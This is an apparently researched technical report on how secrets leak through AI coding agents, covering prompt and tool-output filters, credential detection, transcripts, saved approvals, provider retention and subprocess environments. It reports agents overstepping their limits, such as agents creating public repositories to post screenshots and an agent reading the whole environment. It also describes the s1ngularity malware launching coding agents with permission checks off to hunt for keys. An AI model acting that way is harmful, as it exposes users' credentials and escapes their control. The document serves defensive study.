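A filter on the prompt acts earliest. In Claude Code, a prompt hook can block the prompt or add text to it, but Anthropic lists no field for removing a key and sending the rest. A blocked prompt never reaches the model, but its text can stay in the transcript and the prompt history, and Anthropic says that blocking does not keep a secret off the disk. If the hook takes longer than 30 seconds, Claude Code sends the prompt anyway by default.

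For credentials that the agent finds by itself, the tool result is the most useful place to filter, because the model has not yet received the value. Claude Code lets a hook replace a tool's output there. Anthropic warns that the replacement changes only what the model receives, and that telemetry (usage data that the program can send to a monitoring system) keeps the original. If the replacement for a built-in tool's output has the wrong structure, Claude Code ignores it and passes the original to the model, including any credentials. The hook runs only when a tool succeeds. Failed calls trigger a different hook, and a developer who forgets it will miss the error messages in which connection strings tend to appear.

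Checking the model request covers more than filtering tool-call arguments, because the request also includes pasted keys, instruction files, tool results and whatever the agent has restored from an old session. Xia and Park compare running this check in a separate network proxy with running it inside the agent program. A proxy can serve several agents without changes to any of them, but it receives only the finished request and can't easily determine which values a local command will need later. It may also require the user to install a certificate that lets it read encrypted traffic. Xia and Park prefer a filter inside the agent program because it can mask a value on the way out and restore it when a command runs.

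Of the filters, only those on arguments can distinguish a permitted use of a credential from a forbidden one. A model may need a password for the company's database but should not send it to an outside website, and the difference shows only when the model fills in a tool call. *The Claws in Plain Sight* (2026) argues for a check at this step on whether a particular piece of data may go into a particular field, for that purpose and to that destination. Confirming that the tool exists and that the call is well formed is not enough.

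Hermes has a simple version of such a check. According to Nous Research, it asks for approval before a `curl` or `wget` command, which transfers data over the web, sends a credential file or a variable with a secret-sounding name in the body of a request. It doesn't flag a credential in the header that web services normally use for logging in. Hermes checks where the credential is going but doesn't change the text in the conversation.

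Masking arguments on the screen can make it harder for users to oversee the agent. *The Claws in Plain Sight* points out that an auditor with the raw arguments can see an improper transfer directly, but a user who gets only a summary of the action may never notice it. Showing the destination and a placeholder that names the credential would give the user enough information to object.

Some text reaches the model without a tool call. When a user mentions a file with `@`, Claude Code normally inserts the file's contents while building the prompt, so no check on tool-call arguments runs, even one that covers every file the model asks to read. A rule that denies reading the file does block the mention.

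Scanning logs and repositories comes last in this sequence. It can find copies that other filters missed, but only in saved text. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) notes that an agent can leak a credential through transient output that nobody stores in a form a scanner can search.

### How a filter recognises a credential

A filter has to tell credentials from other text wherever it is placed, and most filters do this by matching patterns. Hermes looks for about 40 known prefixes, such as `ghp_`, which starts many GitHub tokens, and for the lines that mark the beginning and end of a private key. It also looks for suspicious names next to a value, as in `PGPASSWORD=`.

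Pattern matching works best when the issuer has designed the credential for it. The Apache Software Foundation's *Noisy Secrets* specification describes bearer credentials that are deliberately easy to detect after a leak. Each contains a checksum, a few characters calculated from the rest, so a scanner can repeat the calculation and discard most lookalikes. The credential can also include a hint about who issued it, so the finder knows where to report it.

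A password that a person has chosen, such as `tulip-harbour-62`, has nothing to mark it as secret except the word "password" beside it, and source code is full of harmless lines with similar wording, such as `MAX_TOKENS=100`. Hermes therefore skips its name-based checks on file contents and on the output of most commands. This avoids damaging code, but a plain password can get through.

A simple pattern can also miss a key because of the text around it. Xia and Park found a real Azure key in an agent's session log after a debugging command had listed the programs running on the machine. The key was a fallback value in the middle of a longer expression on one program's command line. A scanner that matched a name, an equals sign and a key would have missed it.

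Looser patterns produce false matches. *Carried-Over and Agent-Native Threats in the Supply Chain of LLM Agent Skills* (2026) searched the code of skills on the ClawHub marketplace for print statements that might expose credentials. Of 433 skills with signs of a credential within four lines of the statement, only 22 printed a real secret. The rest printed things like server names, file paths, credential names or values the code had already masked. Searching more lines around each statement added at least 273 skills. The researchers sampled 34 of these and found one real leak.

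The search also missed some leaks. In a separate group of 652 skills, where the signs of a credential were further from the print statement, about 11% of a sample were real leaks, which suggests roughly 70 more. These figures come from searching program code, and filtering printed text is easier, but they show that a nearby credential-like word is a weak clue.

False matches can corrupt an agent's work as well as waste a reviewer's time, because the model works from the altered text. Hermes turned redaction off by default in version 2026.4.30 after redacting strings that only resembled secrets had mangled tool output and corrupted edits, according to release notes copied in *chore(deps): update dependency nousresearch/hermes-agent to v2026.4.30*. The developers have since turned it back on by default.

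*String Redaction Library* (Willison, 2026) describes a method that needs no list of credential formats. It uses features such as the ratio of vowels to consonants and the presence of digits to flag strings that don't resemble English. This can catch a random token from an obscure service. But it also flags hashes, which are common in software work because Git identifies every commit by one, and it is unlikely to catch a password made of ordinary words.

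Matching known values removes the need to guess which strings are credentials. Sim, an open-source system for running AI workflows, supplies credentials to each run from its own settings, so it has their exact values. Before it sends text to a model, returns a tool's result or writes a record, it replaces each value with the name of its variable, such as `{{STRIPE_KEY}}`. The name lets an engineer see which credential a failed request used.

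Sim replaces a value only if it has at least eight characters. Short values, such as small numbers or environment names, are so common in ordinary data that replacing them all would garble the text. Replacing them would also hide little, since a reader could often infer a very short value from its context. Sim's developers considered measuring randomness instead, but a valid credential can be repetitive or entirely numeric, and length better predicts how often a string will appear by chance.

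The samples in the dbt-mcp advisory show how the two methods differ. A pattern for keys that begin with `sk-` finds `sk-prod-abc123xyz`, whoever supplied it, but misses the sample database password, `hunter2`. Sim's matcher would find the key if Sim had supplied it to the run, but would miss `hunter2` because it has only seven characters. If Sim had supplied a longer password with no recognisable format, its matcher would find it and the `sk-` pattern would not.

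Known-value matching has two other limits. It compares exact characters, so it misses a hash or a re-encoded version of the credential. It also works only on values registered beforehand, which is a serious drawback for a coding agent because the credentials that cause trouble are often unregistered, such as a password in an old settings file or a key that a user has just pasted. A sensible filter would match every registered value and use patterns for the rest.

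Even that combination has trouble with a credential that reaches the context in pieces. Xia and Park planted 852 fake credentials in 200 sessions, and a pattern-based filter leaked 23.5% of them. The leaked credentials were the 200 that appeared in separate parts. SlotGuard, which also tracks links between related pieces of text, leaked none, but Xia and Park built the test data themselves and haven't yet tried SlotGuard on records of real work.

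## Copies in transcripts, settings files and provider storage

A credential that gets past the filters, or that arrived before anyone set them up, usually ends up in several stores. For example, within a day of an agent reading a database password from a settings file, the password may also be in a session file in the developer's home folder, in a saved approval inside the project, on the model provider's servers and in a backup. Deleting one copy does not remove the others.

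| Store | What it holds | Who can read it | How long it lasts | How to delete it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code session files | Prompts, file contents and command output | The user and any program running as the user | 30 days by default, with exceptions | `claude purge`, or by hand |
| Approved commands in the project's settings file | Some commands in full, with any credential in them | The same, plus anyone who gets a copy of the project | Until someone edits the file | Edit the file; published copies remain |
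| Anthropic's servers | Prompts and model outputs | Anthropic, under its terms | 30 days or 5 years, depending on the account | Delete web sessions; otherwise wait for the period to end |
| Feedback reports to Anthropic | The full conversation | Anthropic, and the public if the user also opens a GitHub issue | 5 years | Wait for the period to end |
| Log or trace service | Whatever the operator chose to record | Staff with access to the service | The operator decides | At the service |
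| Backups and synced folders | Everything in the folders they copy | Anyone with access to the backup or account | The backup schedule decides | In each backup |

### Session files

Claude Code keeps its working data in `~/.claude` in the user's home directory. Anthropic describes the files there as plaintext and warns that anything passing through a tool goes into a transcript, including file contents, command output and pasted text. Only the operating system's file permissions protect these files. A key that the user pastes into a prompt can also end up in `history.jsonl`, which stores prompts from all the user's projects.

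A single Claude Code session can leave data in several files. Subagents write their own files, with names that begin with `agent-`, according to Glama's *Claude Code Data Sources*, a technical reference for a tool that reads them. Claude Code also stores file snapshots, debugging logs and a scratchpad folder for the model's drafts and helper scripts. A developer who finds a password in the main session file and deletes only that file may leave a copy in one of the others.

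By default, Claude Code deletes transcripts older than 30 days. The `cleanupPeriodDays` setting can shorten this to a minimum of one day, because Claude Code rejects a value of zero. A user can set the environment variable `CLAUDE_CODE_SKIP_PROMPT_HISTORY` to stop Claude Code from writing transcripts and prompt history, but then has no transcript to resume the session from.

The cleanup leaves some files in place. Unless the user sets a separate limit, Claude Code normally keeps the transcript of any session started or last continued in Claude Desktop or Cowork, Anthropic's desktop products, however old it is. The cleanup also skips the memory files that Claude Code saves for later sessions. It doesn't run in scripted sessions that use the `--bare` option, so a build server that ran only those sessions would never run the cleanup. It also pauses whenever Claude Code can't safely determine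 the retention period, for instance because a misplaced comma prevents it from parsing a settings file, and the user may learn of this only from a warning on the status screen.

Some users lengthen the retention period. A guide on DEV Community, a site where programmers publish articles, treats the automatic deletion as a loss and explains how to search and export old sessions. Glama recommends a high value to preserve history. Keeping sessions longer helps users find old work, such as last month's database fix, but the same session may well contain the database password.

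Other agents leave similar records. Codex stores its sessions as text files under `~/.codex/sessions`, while Hermes uses a database. The format affects how easily a user can erase a credential. Text files are easy to edit, but deleting a row from a database such as SQLite normally only marks its space as free, so the old text can stay in the file until new data overwrites it.

### Approvals that save the whole command

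Claude Code normally asks before it runs a shell command. If the user answers "Yes, and don't ask again", Claude Code adds a rule to `.claude/settings.local.json` in the project folder and runs matching commands without asking. As The Hacker News explains, the rule is either a pattern, such as `npm test *`, or one exact command. If the exact command begins with `PGPASSWORD='tulip-harbour-62'`, the file contains the password in plain text. The 30-day cleanup doesn't delete the file, because it is a project settings file rather than a session record.

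These rules pile up over months of work. Apiiro, a security company, studied public copies of the file in November 2026. *Claude Code speichert Passwörter in Freigaben* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that one in ten of the files larger than 8 kilobytes contained a real secret, compared with fewer than one in 500 of those under 500 bytes.

A rule with a password in it also stops matching the command when the password changes. Claude Code then asks for approval again, and a user who gives the same answer saves the new password beside the old one.

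Apiiro compared 16 coding agents and found only Claude Code writing complete approved commands to a project file by default. It reproduced this behaviour with two recent models, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1, which suggests that the agent program causes it, not any one model.

Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, wrote in a response on the forum Hacker News on 7 November 2026 that Claude Code had not removed secrets from approvals so far. He said the team was looking at ways to prevent the problem, including a basic secret scan, but gave no date.

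In the meantime, a user can keep the password out of the rule by having the command refer to a variable such as `$DB_URL`. Approving a pattern also keeps individual arguments out of the file, but it lets the agent run more commands. The rule `Bash(npm run:*)`, for example, allows every script that the project defines, including one the agent has just added.

### How the settings file becomes public

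When Claude Code first writes this file in a Git repository, it adds the file to the user's global ignore list, so Git normally leaves it out of new commits. The list applies only to that user on that computer, and Claude Code adds nothing to the project's own `.gitignore`, so a colleague who copies the project doesn't get the protection. Ignore lists also have no effect on files that Git already tracks. Once someone has committed the settings file, each new approval can be included in the next commit, and Claude Code gives no warning.

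Credentials saved in a project's `.claude` folder can also leak when a developer publishes the project as a software package. npm, the main public registry for JavaScript packages, receives an archive of the project folder. Developers can leave files out by naming them in `.npmignore` or by listing only the files they want to include, but npm doesn't exclude `.claude` by default or warn about it.

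Lakera, a security company, monitored the npm registry and downloaded each new or updated package. Of about 46,500 packages, 428 contained the settings file, and 33 of those files, in 30 packages, contained credentials. The credentials included GitHub tokens, Telegram bot tokens and tokens for publishing to npm, which a thief could use to release a malicious update to someone else's software.

TechTalks' *Claude Code is leaking API keys into public package registries* (2026) describes these credentials as live. Lakera's own report doesn't call them live, and its list includes test logins for accounts on developers' own machines. The number of credentials that worked is unknown.

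Apiiro ran a much larger study. Between 1 and 3 November 2026, it found 104,185 public copies of the settings file on GitHub, of which 1,122 (about 1.1%) contained at least one secret. It also searched older versions of the file, the shared settings files that teams commit deliberately, and agent transcripts stored in repositories. In total, it counted 2,539 secrets in 1,994 repositories.

InfoQ's *Claude Code Has Been Leaking Secrets through its "Don't Ask Again" Feature* (2026) instead reports 1,122 secrets in the settings files and another 1,160 elsewhere, which add up to only 2,282. The discrepancy arises because 1,122 is the number of files, and those files contained 1,379 different secrets.

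| Where Apiiro found the secrets | Number |
|---|---|
| Current copies of `settings.local.json` (1,122 files) | 1,379 |
| Only in older versions of that file, in Git history | 734 |
| Shared settings files, stored transcripts and other places (by subtraction) | 426 |
| **Total** | **2,539** |

To count as a secret, a value had to match a known key format or be a password or token paired with a publicly reachable server, and an AI model had to confirm the match. Apiiro, which sells security products, didn't try any of the credentials. One company it notified confirmed that its key had been working, but the total is still a count of plausible credentials.

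More than a third of the 1,379 credentials give direct access to a database. The Hacker News lists an administrator's cloud key belonging to a database vendor and the owner password of a medical-records database among the worst cases. In half of the affected repositories, the file had been public for at least 217 days.

Lakera found credentials in one settings file in 13, while Apiiro found them in one in 93. Part of the gap is probably because Lakera counted local test logins, which Apiiro would have left out unless they matched a known key format. Lakera also looked only at recently released or updated packages, whose developers may have approved commands for logging in and publishing. Neither rate applies to private projects, where nobody has done a comparable count.

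In an earlier study, UpGuard collected 18,470 of these configuration files from GitHub to learn which permissions developers grant, and assumed that the files contained no credentials. If Apiiro's rate held for that collection, about 200 of the files contained credentials. ironPeak's *Leaking secrets from the claud* (2026) warned in February that developers were pushing agents' configuration folders, including secrets, to public repositories. According to Cornelißen, Apiiro found that people had been reporting the behaviour to Anthropic since August 2025 and had received no reply.

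IT Post's *「次から聞かないで」で鍵まで保存。Claude Codeの設定ファイルから秘密情報2,539件、Apiiroが公表* (2026) reports Cherny's view that people created and checked in the public copies of the settings files by hand. Apiiro's data fits this view poorly. In 539 of the 1,105 repositories whose history Apiiro traced, a commit crediting Claude as co-author had changed the file. The credit doesn't show who chose to include the file, and in many cases the user may have told Claude to commit everything. But Claude was involved when a check could have stopped the leak. Cornelißen notes that Claude Code's commit instructions warn about `.env` and `credentials.json` but don't mention its own settings file.

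### What the provider keeps

Anthropic's retention periods for Claude Code depend on the account. As of May 2026, Anthropic kept data from its consumer plans (Free, Pro and Max) for five years if the user allowed it to use the data to improve models, and for 30 days if not. The standard period for commercial customers was 30 days. Companies on its Enterprise plan could arrange for zero data retention, but had to do so separately for each new organisation they created.

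When a user runs the `/bug` command, Claude Code sends Anthropic the full conversation, including code. Anthropic keeps it for five years, even if the user is a commercial customer with a 30-day retention period. The command can also open an issue in a public GitHub repository. People tend to report bugs when something has failed, which is also when connection strings turn up in error messages. An administrator can disable the command by setting `DISABLE_BUG_COMMAND`. The short survey that asks how a session is going sends only the rating.

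Five years of storage matters more because many credentials don't expire quickly. GitGuardian found that 64% of the secrets exposed in 2022 still worked in 2025, according to SC Media.

Users have few ways to delete the provider's copy early. In Claude Code on the web, which runs the agent on a machine managed by Anthropic, deleting a session permanently removes its event data. For sessions on the user's own computer, deleting the local transcript does not delete what Anthropic has already received.

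A provider may also hold more than the conversation. Sonar's *Your secrets are leaking to AI coding agents* describes how a security researcher recorded the network traffic of Grok Build, xAI's coding agent, and found it uploading entire Git repositories to cloud storage. The researcher had put a decoy API key and database password in a `.env` file, and both appeared unaltered in the traffic. A complete repository includes its history, so such an upload can contain passwords that developers have deleted from the current files. Retention terms for prompts may not cover this copy, and users who don't know it exists have no reason to ask for its deletion.

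### Training on stored conversations

Anthropic trains new models on data from consumer accounts, including Claude Code sessions, when the model-improvement setting is on. A key pasted into Claude Code on a Pro account with that setting on can therefore become training data. Anthropic doesn't train generative models on commercial customers' code or prompts unless the customer has chosen to provide them, for example through the Development Partner Program.

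Under Anthropic's terms, the conversation may enter training, but whether a later model would repeat that key to a stranger is conjecture. Language models do memorise some strings, especially ones that recur often in their training data, so this is possible. For a stranger to use the key, however, it would have to get through any filtering of the training data, and the model would have to memorise a random string that may appear in only one conversation. The stranger would then have to extract the key, recognise which service it belongs to and try it while it still works.

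The stored conversation is the more immediate concern because anyone who gains access to it can read the key as the user pasted it, usually near the name of the service. Turning off the training setting protects later sessions, but it can't remove a conversation from a model that Anthropic has already trained on it.

### Logs, traces and backups

By default, Claude Code sends usage metrics to Statsig, an analytics service, and error logs to Sentry, an error-reporting service. Anthropic says the metrics contain no code or file paths, but gives no such assurance about the error logs. Users can turn off both.

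A company's own monitoring is more likely to contain credentials. Trace services record each step of an agent's work so that engineers can find out why a task failed, and the most useful traces include the prompts and tool results. Claude Code's telemetry can keep the original tool output even when a hook has masked it for the model. Every engineer with access to the service can then search this additional copy, which lasts for as long as the company has configured. Records without arguments or results, like those from NVIDIA's tracing, avoid most of the problem but are less helpful for debugging.

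Deleting transcripts after a fixed period doesn't remove the copies in backups. Apple's Time Machine, for example, normally copies the home folder, including `~/.claude`, and keeps weekly backups until the backup disk fills up. A transcript that Claude Code deletes after 30 days can remain there for years. Restoring the folder after a disk failure also restores any passwords in those transcripts.

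File-syncing services also spread copies. *I Moved a Folder*, an anonymous article in Daily AI News, describes how its writer found secrets in saved Claude Code approvals while moving a development folder out of iCloud, Apple's online storage. iCloud would normally have copied any approvals saved in that folder to Apple's servers and the owner's other synced computers. This is one person's anecdote, but keeping projects in a synced folder is common, and a `.gitignore` file doesn't stop iCloud from copying the files it lists.

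### Who reads the copies later

The agent reads old transcripts more often than anyone else does, because it reloads them when a user resumes a session. Resuming on the 29th day of a 30-day retention period sends the provider a new copy just before the old one was due to be deleted.

Other agents and tools can read the same files. The DEV Community guide covers five open-source programs for searching and exporting Claude Code sessions, and Glama documents a tool that makes session data available to a model. A developer might use such a tool to ask another company's agent how the first agent solved a problem. If the old session contains a password, the second company may receive it too, even though the developer never showed it to that agent.

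Malware needs no special access either. Unless a sandbox confines it, a malicious package that the user or the agent installs runs with the user's file permissions and credentials. Docker's *Coding Agent Horror Stories* describes coding agents themselves as running with the same access.

In the s1ngularity campaign of August 2025, attackers published malicious versions of Nx, a popular build tool, on npm. On installation, a script collected GitHub and npm tokens, SSH keys and other credentials. It also looked for Claude Code, Gemini CLI and Amazon Q. It started each one it found, with permission checks switched off, and prompted it to list files that might contain cryptocurrency wallets or keys. The script then posted what it had gathered to a public repository, with a name beginning `s1ngularity-repository`, in the victim's GitHub account.

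The attackers' prompt focused on wallets and key files and didn't single out transcripts. But a script running as the user can open a transcript as easily as an SSH key, and credentials in old sessions appear next to the names of the systems they unlock.

According to SC Media, GitGuardian's analysis of Shai-Hulud 2 found that roughly 33,000 secrets appeared nearly 300,000 times on the compromised machines, or about nine times each on average. Some of those copies were on different machines, and the figure isn't specific to coding agents, but an owner who has deleted one copy should still expect more. At the time of the analysis, 3,760 of the secrets still worked.

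### Searching for copies

An owner has to find the copies of a credential before deleting them. A search can show that a copy exists, but an empty result doesn't rule out copies in places the search didn't cover or in forms it couldn't recognise.

Apiiro tested two widely used secret scanners on 1,122 settings files in which it had already found secrets. According to IT Post, gitleaks flagged 564 of the files, TruffleHog flagged 643, and both missed 215. Together they caught about four files in five. The true share may be lower, because the test left out files whose secrets Apiiro had itself missed. The scanners do best with keys in a recognisable format, and fewer than half of the 1,379 secrets had one.

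An owner who knows the credential can search for the exact value instead, which works for a password in any format. Session files in JSON format represent a line break as the characters `\n`, so searching for a multi-line private key as it appears in the original file will fail, but searching for a distinctive piece of one line will work. The search command also contains the credential, so typing it into a terminal may save another copy in the shell's history. Asking the agent to do the search is worse, because the value then goes into a new transcript and back to the provider.

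Some copies are in images. Glow's *PixelLeak* describes how agents put more than 13,000 internal images from over 300 organisations on public GitHub pages. Heaton (2026) explains in *Nobody attacked. The AI agent published the screenshots itself* that developers had asked for before-and-after pictures of their changes. GitHub's command-line program couldn't attach an image to a proposed change, so the agents created public repositories for the pictures. Most text scanners would miss a key visible in one of these images.

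In 93% of Glow's cases, the repository was under an employee's personal username. A company that searched only its own GitHub organisation would have missed those images.

### Erasing what the search finds

Tools such as agentsweep can redact credentials in old transcripts. Ishannaik's *Every AI coding agent writes the secrets you paste* presents this open-source program, which searches the local histories of about 30 agents, including Claude Code, Codex and Cursor. It uses about 191 detection rules, mostly for known kinds of key, and changes nothing until the user types a confirmation.

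Redacting a transcript keeps the rest of the conversation for anyone who still needs it. If the session is resumed, the agent may mishandle the placeholder, as Hermes did with masked arguments. Agentsweep saves a `.bak` backup before it edits a file so that the user can undo the change. The backup still contains the credential, so the user has to delete it after checking the result.

Deleting whole sessions is more thorough, because it doesn't depend on recognising the credential. Claude Code's `claude purge` command removes a project's transcripts and saved memory, its debugging logs and file snapshots, and its lines in the prompt history. It shows the full list first and asks for confirmation. Anthropic is unusually specific about what the command leaves behind:

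- The scratchpad stays in the system's temporary folder until the user or the operating system clears it.
- Images from the purged sessions remain until the ordinary cleanup reaches them.
- The folders `shell-snapshots/` and `backups/` remain, because they don't belong to any one project.
- Heap snapshots, which are copies of the program's memory that a user can create for debugging, contain the full conversation and any credentials the program held. Neither the purge nor the 30-day cleanup deletes them.

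The purge doesn't delete the project's `settings.local.json` either, so a password in a saved approval stays there until the user opens the file and removes the rule. Cornelißen recommends checking the file even in projects that have never been on GitHub, since malware on the machine can also read it.

Deleting a file that contains a credential and committing the change removes the credential only from the current version of a Git repository. It remains in older commits, as Endor Labs' *Secrets in AI-Generated Code* points out. In such commits, Apiiro found 734 secrets that no longer appeared in any current copy of the settings file. To remove them, the owner has to rewrite the history. A tool such as `git filter-repo` rebuilds every commit from the point where the credential first appeared, and the owner then force-pushes the result to replace the history on the server.

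After a credential is removed from a repository's history, new downloads normally don't include it. Earlier copies don't change, and a colleague who has one can bring the deleted commits back by merging them into new work. The hosting service may also keep the old commits for a while, so someone who knows a commit's identifier, or follows a link from an old proposed change, can still open it. Apiiro found 211 forks of 74 affected repositories that still carried the same secrets as the originals.

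Rewriting the commit history also gives the rebuilt commits new identifiers, so everyone else on the project has to replace their local copy and move any unfinished work to the new one.

Published packages are even harder to withdraw. Lakera describes npm's package archives as permanent. Deprecating a version takes it out of ordinary installations, but the archive and the copies cached on other machines remain available. Lakera therefore advises developers to treat any credential in a published package as compromised from the moment of publication, no matter when they discover it.

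## Credentials inherited by subprocesses

Purging transcripts and settings files has no effect on programs that are already running. A key that a developer set in a terminal on Monday may still be in the memory of the agent, a test server and two tool servers on Thursday, even if no file on the machine contains it. These programs inherited the key as an environment variable.

### From the terminal to the test

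Suppose a developer types `export STRIPE_KEY=...` to set the key for a payment service, then starts a coding agent in the same terminal. On Linux and macOS, the key usually travels like this:

1. The terminal's shell starts the agent and gives it a copy of every exported variable, including `STRIPE_KEY`.
2. The model requests `npm test`, which runs a JavaScript project's tests. The agent starts a new shell for the command, with a copy of the agent's variables.
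3. That shell starts npm with another copy, and npm starts the test program with one more.
4. The test program reads `STRIPE_KEY` and uses it to call the payment service.

Five programs now have their own copies of the key. If the developer runs `unset STRIPE_KEY` in the terminal, the agent keeps its copy and passes it to every command it starts afterwards. A subprocess can't change its parent's copy either, so asking the agent to run `unset STRIPE_KEY` achieves almost nothing. Most agents run the next command in a fresh shell that again starts from the agent's copy.

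The tool-call argument in this example, `npm test`, contains neither the key nor the variable's name, so a filter on arguments has nothing to match. Many ordinary commands can use credentials that don't appear in their arguments. For example, `aws s3 ls`, which lists a company's cloud storage, takes Amazon keys from the environment if it finds them there.

The test needed the key, and the model never received it. But the agent passes the same variables to commands that don't need them. `npm install` can run scripts that came with a downloaded package, and a malicious script could read `STRIPE_KEY` and send it to an attacker. A command can also print every variable, as happened with the assistant that read the whole environment during a code review. Preventing this means removing variables before the child program starts.

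### Codex's environment policy

Codex has settings for this under `shell_environment_policy` in `config.toml`. OpenAI's *Configuration Reference* defines each setting, and OpenAI's *Advanced Configuration* explains that the built-in name filter runs before the user's own rules. *Codex CLI Shell Environment Policy*, an independent guide by Vaughan, gives the full order:

| Step | Setting | What Codex does | Default |
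|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `inherit` | Starts from all of its own variables (`all`), a small basic set such as `PATH` and `HOME` (`core`), or nothing (`none`) | `all` |
| 2 | `ignore_default_excludes` | Removes variables with KEY, SECRET or TOKEN in their names, unless this setting is `true` | `false`, so the filter is on |
| 3 | `exclude` | Removes variables whose names match the user's patterns, such as `AWS_*` | No patterns |
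| 4 | `include_only` | Keeps only variables whose names match this list, if the list has any entries | Empty, so no effect |
| 5 | `set` | Adds or replaces variables, using values from the configuration file | None |

These defaults come from OpenAI's *Sample Configuration* as of May 2026. Some older guides give `core` as the default for the first step, which was correct until 7 August 2025. Bolin (2025) changed it to `all` in the commit *feat*, calling the old default "too clever" and pointing out that users can choose the environment themselves when they start Codex. Until then, the documentation had said that Codex passed on so little to avoid leaking credentials. Bolin left the name filter on, and it has since been the only step that removes credentials by default.

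The order of the last two steps is less certain than the rest. OpenAI writes that values under `set` always take precedence, and Vaughan takes this to mean that they override the allowlist too. One of OpenAI's examples sets `MY_FLAG` but allows only `PATH` and `HOME`, so whether a command receives `MY_FLAG` depends on which step comes last. If the user also adds `MY_FLAG` to `include_only`, the command receives it in either order.

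`set` is a poor place for a credential because the value would be stored in plain text in `config.toml` and Codex would pass it to every command. Tool servers have their own settings. `env` also takes a value written into the file, but `env_vars` is a better choice because it takes only a variable's name and forwards the value from Codex's environment.

### Claude Code's scrubbing

Claude Code can remove credentials from the programs it starts, but the user has to ask for it by setting the variable `CLAUDE_CODE_SUBPROCESS_ENV_SCRUB` to `1`. According to Anthropic's *Environment variables*, this covers shell commands, hooks and the tool servers that Claude Code runs on the user's machine. It removes:

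- Anthropic and cloud provider credentials
- any other variable that Claude Code recognises as a credential
- credentials inside the web addresses of package registries

Claude Code itself keeps the credentials because it needs them to call the model. An `aws s3 ls` command that relied on keys in the environment will fail, but the conversation will continue.

It is hard to predict what the second item covers, because Anthropic doesn't list in the entry which names or patterns Claude Code recognises. The only addresses mentioned there are package registries, so scrubbing may not remove a database address with a password in it. A user can test this safely by putting a made-up password in `DATABASE_URL`, starting Claude Code with scrubbing on and having it run `printenv DATABASE_URL`.

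On Linux, a shell command could still read a key from Claude Code's own environment after the key is removed from the command's copy. The system presents the starting environment of each running process as a file under `/proc`, and a program can often read those files for other processes of the same user. To prevent this, Claude Code also runs shell commands in a separate process namespace, where they can't see the processes outside. As a result, the agent can't find or stop a test server that the user started in another terminal. Anthropic describes this isolation only for Linux and only for shell commands, so a hook or a tool server loses the variables but may still be able to read them through `/proc`.

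### Hermes Agent's filters

Hermes filters differently depending on which tool starts the program and where it runs. Nous Research documents these rules:

| Where the code runs | What Hermes passes on by default |
|---|---|
| Scripts run with the `execute_code` tool | Only variables with prefixes that Hermes considers safe, and none with KEY, TOKEN, SECRET, PASSWORD, CREDENTIAL, PASSWD or AUTH in the name |
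| Commands in the local terminal | Everything except Hermes's own credentials, such as model provider keys and messaging tokens |
| Commands in a Docker container, over SSH or in the Modal cloud service | No variables from the user's machine |
| Tool servers | Eight basic variables, such as `PATH` and `HOME`, those beginning with `XDG_`, and whatever the server's configuration names |

The local terminal is the most permissive. Its filter withholds only the credentials that Hermes uses, so under these rules every local command receives `STRIPE_KEY`, while tool servers receive it only if the user configures them to. A model could fail to read the key in a script run with `execute_code` and then read it with a one-line terminal command.

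Containers start without the user's variables, but skills and users can add them. A skill can declare the variables it requires, and once a session loads the skill, Hermes passes them to scripts, local commands, Docker and Modal without further configuration. Users can also forward variables by hand. Nous Research warns that code in the container can read a forwarded token and send it elsewhere. Hermes skips its approval prompts for dangerous commands inside containers because the container protects the user's machine, but those commands can still use any GitHub token passed to the container.

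Hermes refuses to pass on its own provider keys and messaging tokens, even if a skill declares them.

### Testing the names

Rules based on names take little effort to apply and don't require knowing the values, but how well they work depends on what developers call their variables. The table shows the result of applying the documented default rules to five variables.

| Variable | What it contains | Codex | Hermes scripts | Hermes local terminal |
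|---|---|---|---|---|
| `STRIPE_SECRET_KEY` | A payment key | Removed | Removed | Passed on |
| `DATABASE_URL` | An address, often with a password | Passed on | Probably removed | Passed on |
| `PGPASSWORD` | A database password | Passed on | Removed | Passed on |
| `SSH_AUTH_SOCK` | The location of a program that signs with the user's private keys | Passed on | Removed | Passed on |
| `TOKENIZERS_PARALLELISM` | A harmless setting for a text-processing library | Removed | Removed | Passed on |

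`DATABASE_URL` is probably the most important variable that Codex's three filter words miss, because the name is so common and the password inside it often opens a production database. They also miss `PGPASSWORD`. Vaughan (2026), in *The Shell Snapshot Blind Spot*, recommends excluding both by name, along with `REDIS_URL` and any variable whose name contains PASSWORD or CREDENTIAL. This list covers only names the user thinks of, so it would miss a variable such as `REPORTING_DB` that a colleague adds later.

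`SSH_AUTH_SOCK` points to a helper program that holds private keys in memory and signs with them on request. A command that receives this variable can log in to the user's servers without reading a key, unless a sandbox blocks the connection or the helper asks the user first. Inspecting the variable's value would not reveal this access, because the value contains no credential.

An allowlist avoids most of these problems by starting from nothing. Bernstein, a program that launches other coding agents, gives each agent a short list of basic variables plus the ones that agent needs to reach its model. Bernstein's *env isolation* gives `DATABASE_URL` as an example of what it drops unless the user adds it. The filtering happens before the agent starts, so the agent can't pass on the password or read it from its own environment. A developer can get a similar effect without extra software by starting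 the agent from a clean environment:

`env -i PATH="$PATH" HOME="$HOME" codex`

Limiting the variables that subprocesses inherit breaks some commands for a while. Build tools depend on variables that few people could list from memory, so the developer discovers the missing ones one failure at a time. This is presumably why `core` was an unpopular default for Codex.

### Letting one token through

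Name filters also remove tokens that a command needs. Vaughan describes a reported Codex fault in which tools that relied on `GITHUB_TOKEN` or `SENTRY_API_TOKEN` failed with an authentication error. Codex had removed the variable without reporting it, so the cause was unclear.

Adding the token to `include_only` doesn't fix this by itself. The name filter runs first, and an allowlist can only keep what is still there. The user has to turn off the name filter and rely on the allowlist instead:

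```toml
[shell_environment_policy]
inherit = "all"
ignore_default_excludes = true
include_only = ["PATH", "HOME", "SENTRY_AUTH_TOKEN"]
```

Vaughan's example for this case starts from `inherit = "core"`, which can't work if the order in the guide is right. The `core` set doesn't include `SENTRY_AUTH_TOKEN`, so the token is already gone when the allowlist is applied.

The protection also depends entirely on the last line. If somebody later deletes it to fix a failing build, the allowlist becomes empty, which Codex treats as no restriction, and every command receives every credential in the environment.

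Even the correct version gives the Sentry token to every command the agent runs, not only the one that needs it. A developer can limit this exposure by putting the token in the environment of a small program that talks to Sentry, and starting that program separately from the agent.

### How a removed credential comes back

A subprocess normally runs under the same user account as the agent, so it can often still read a credential from a file after the variable is removed from its environment. If an Amazon key is in both `AWS_SECRET_ACCESS_KEY` and `~/.aws/credentials`, `aws s3 ls` may still work without the variable because the program reads the file next. Nous Research acknowledges this limit in Hermes, where the file tools block reads of `.env` files but the terminal tool can still print them with `cat`.

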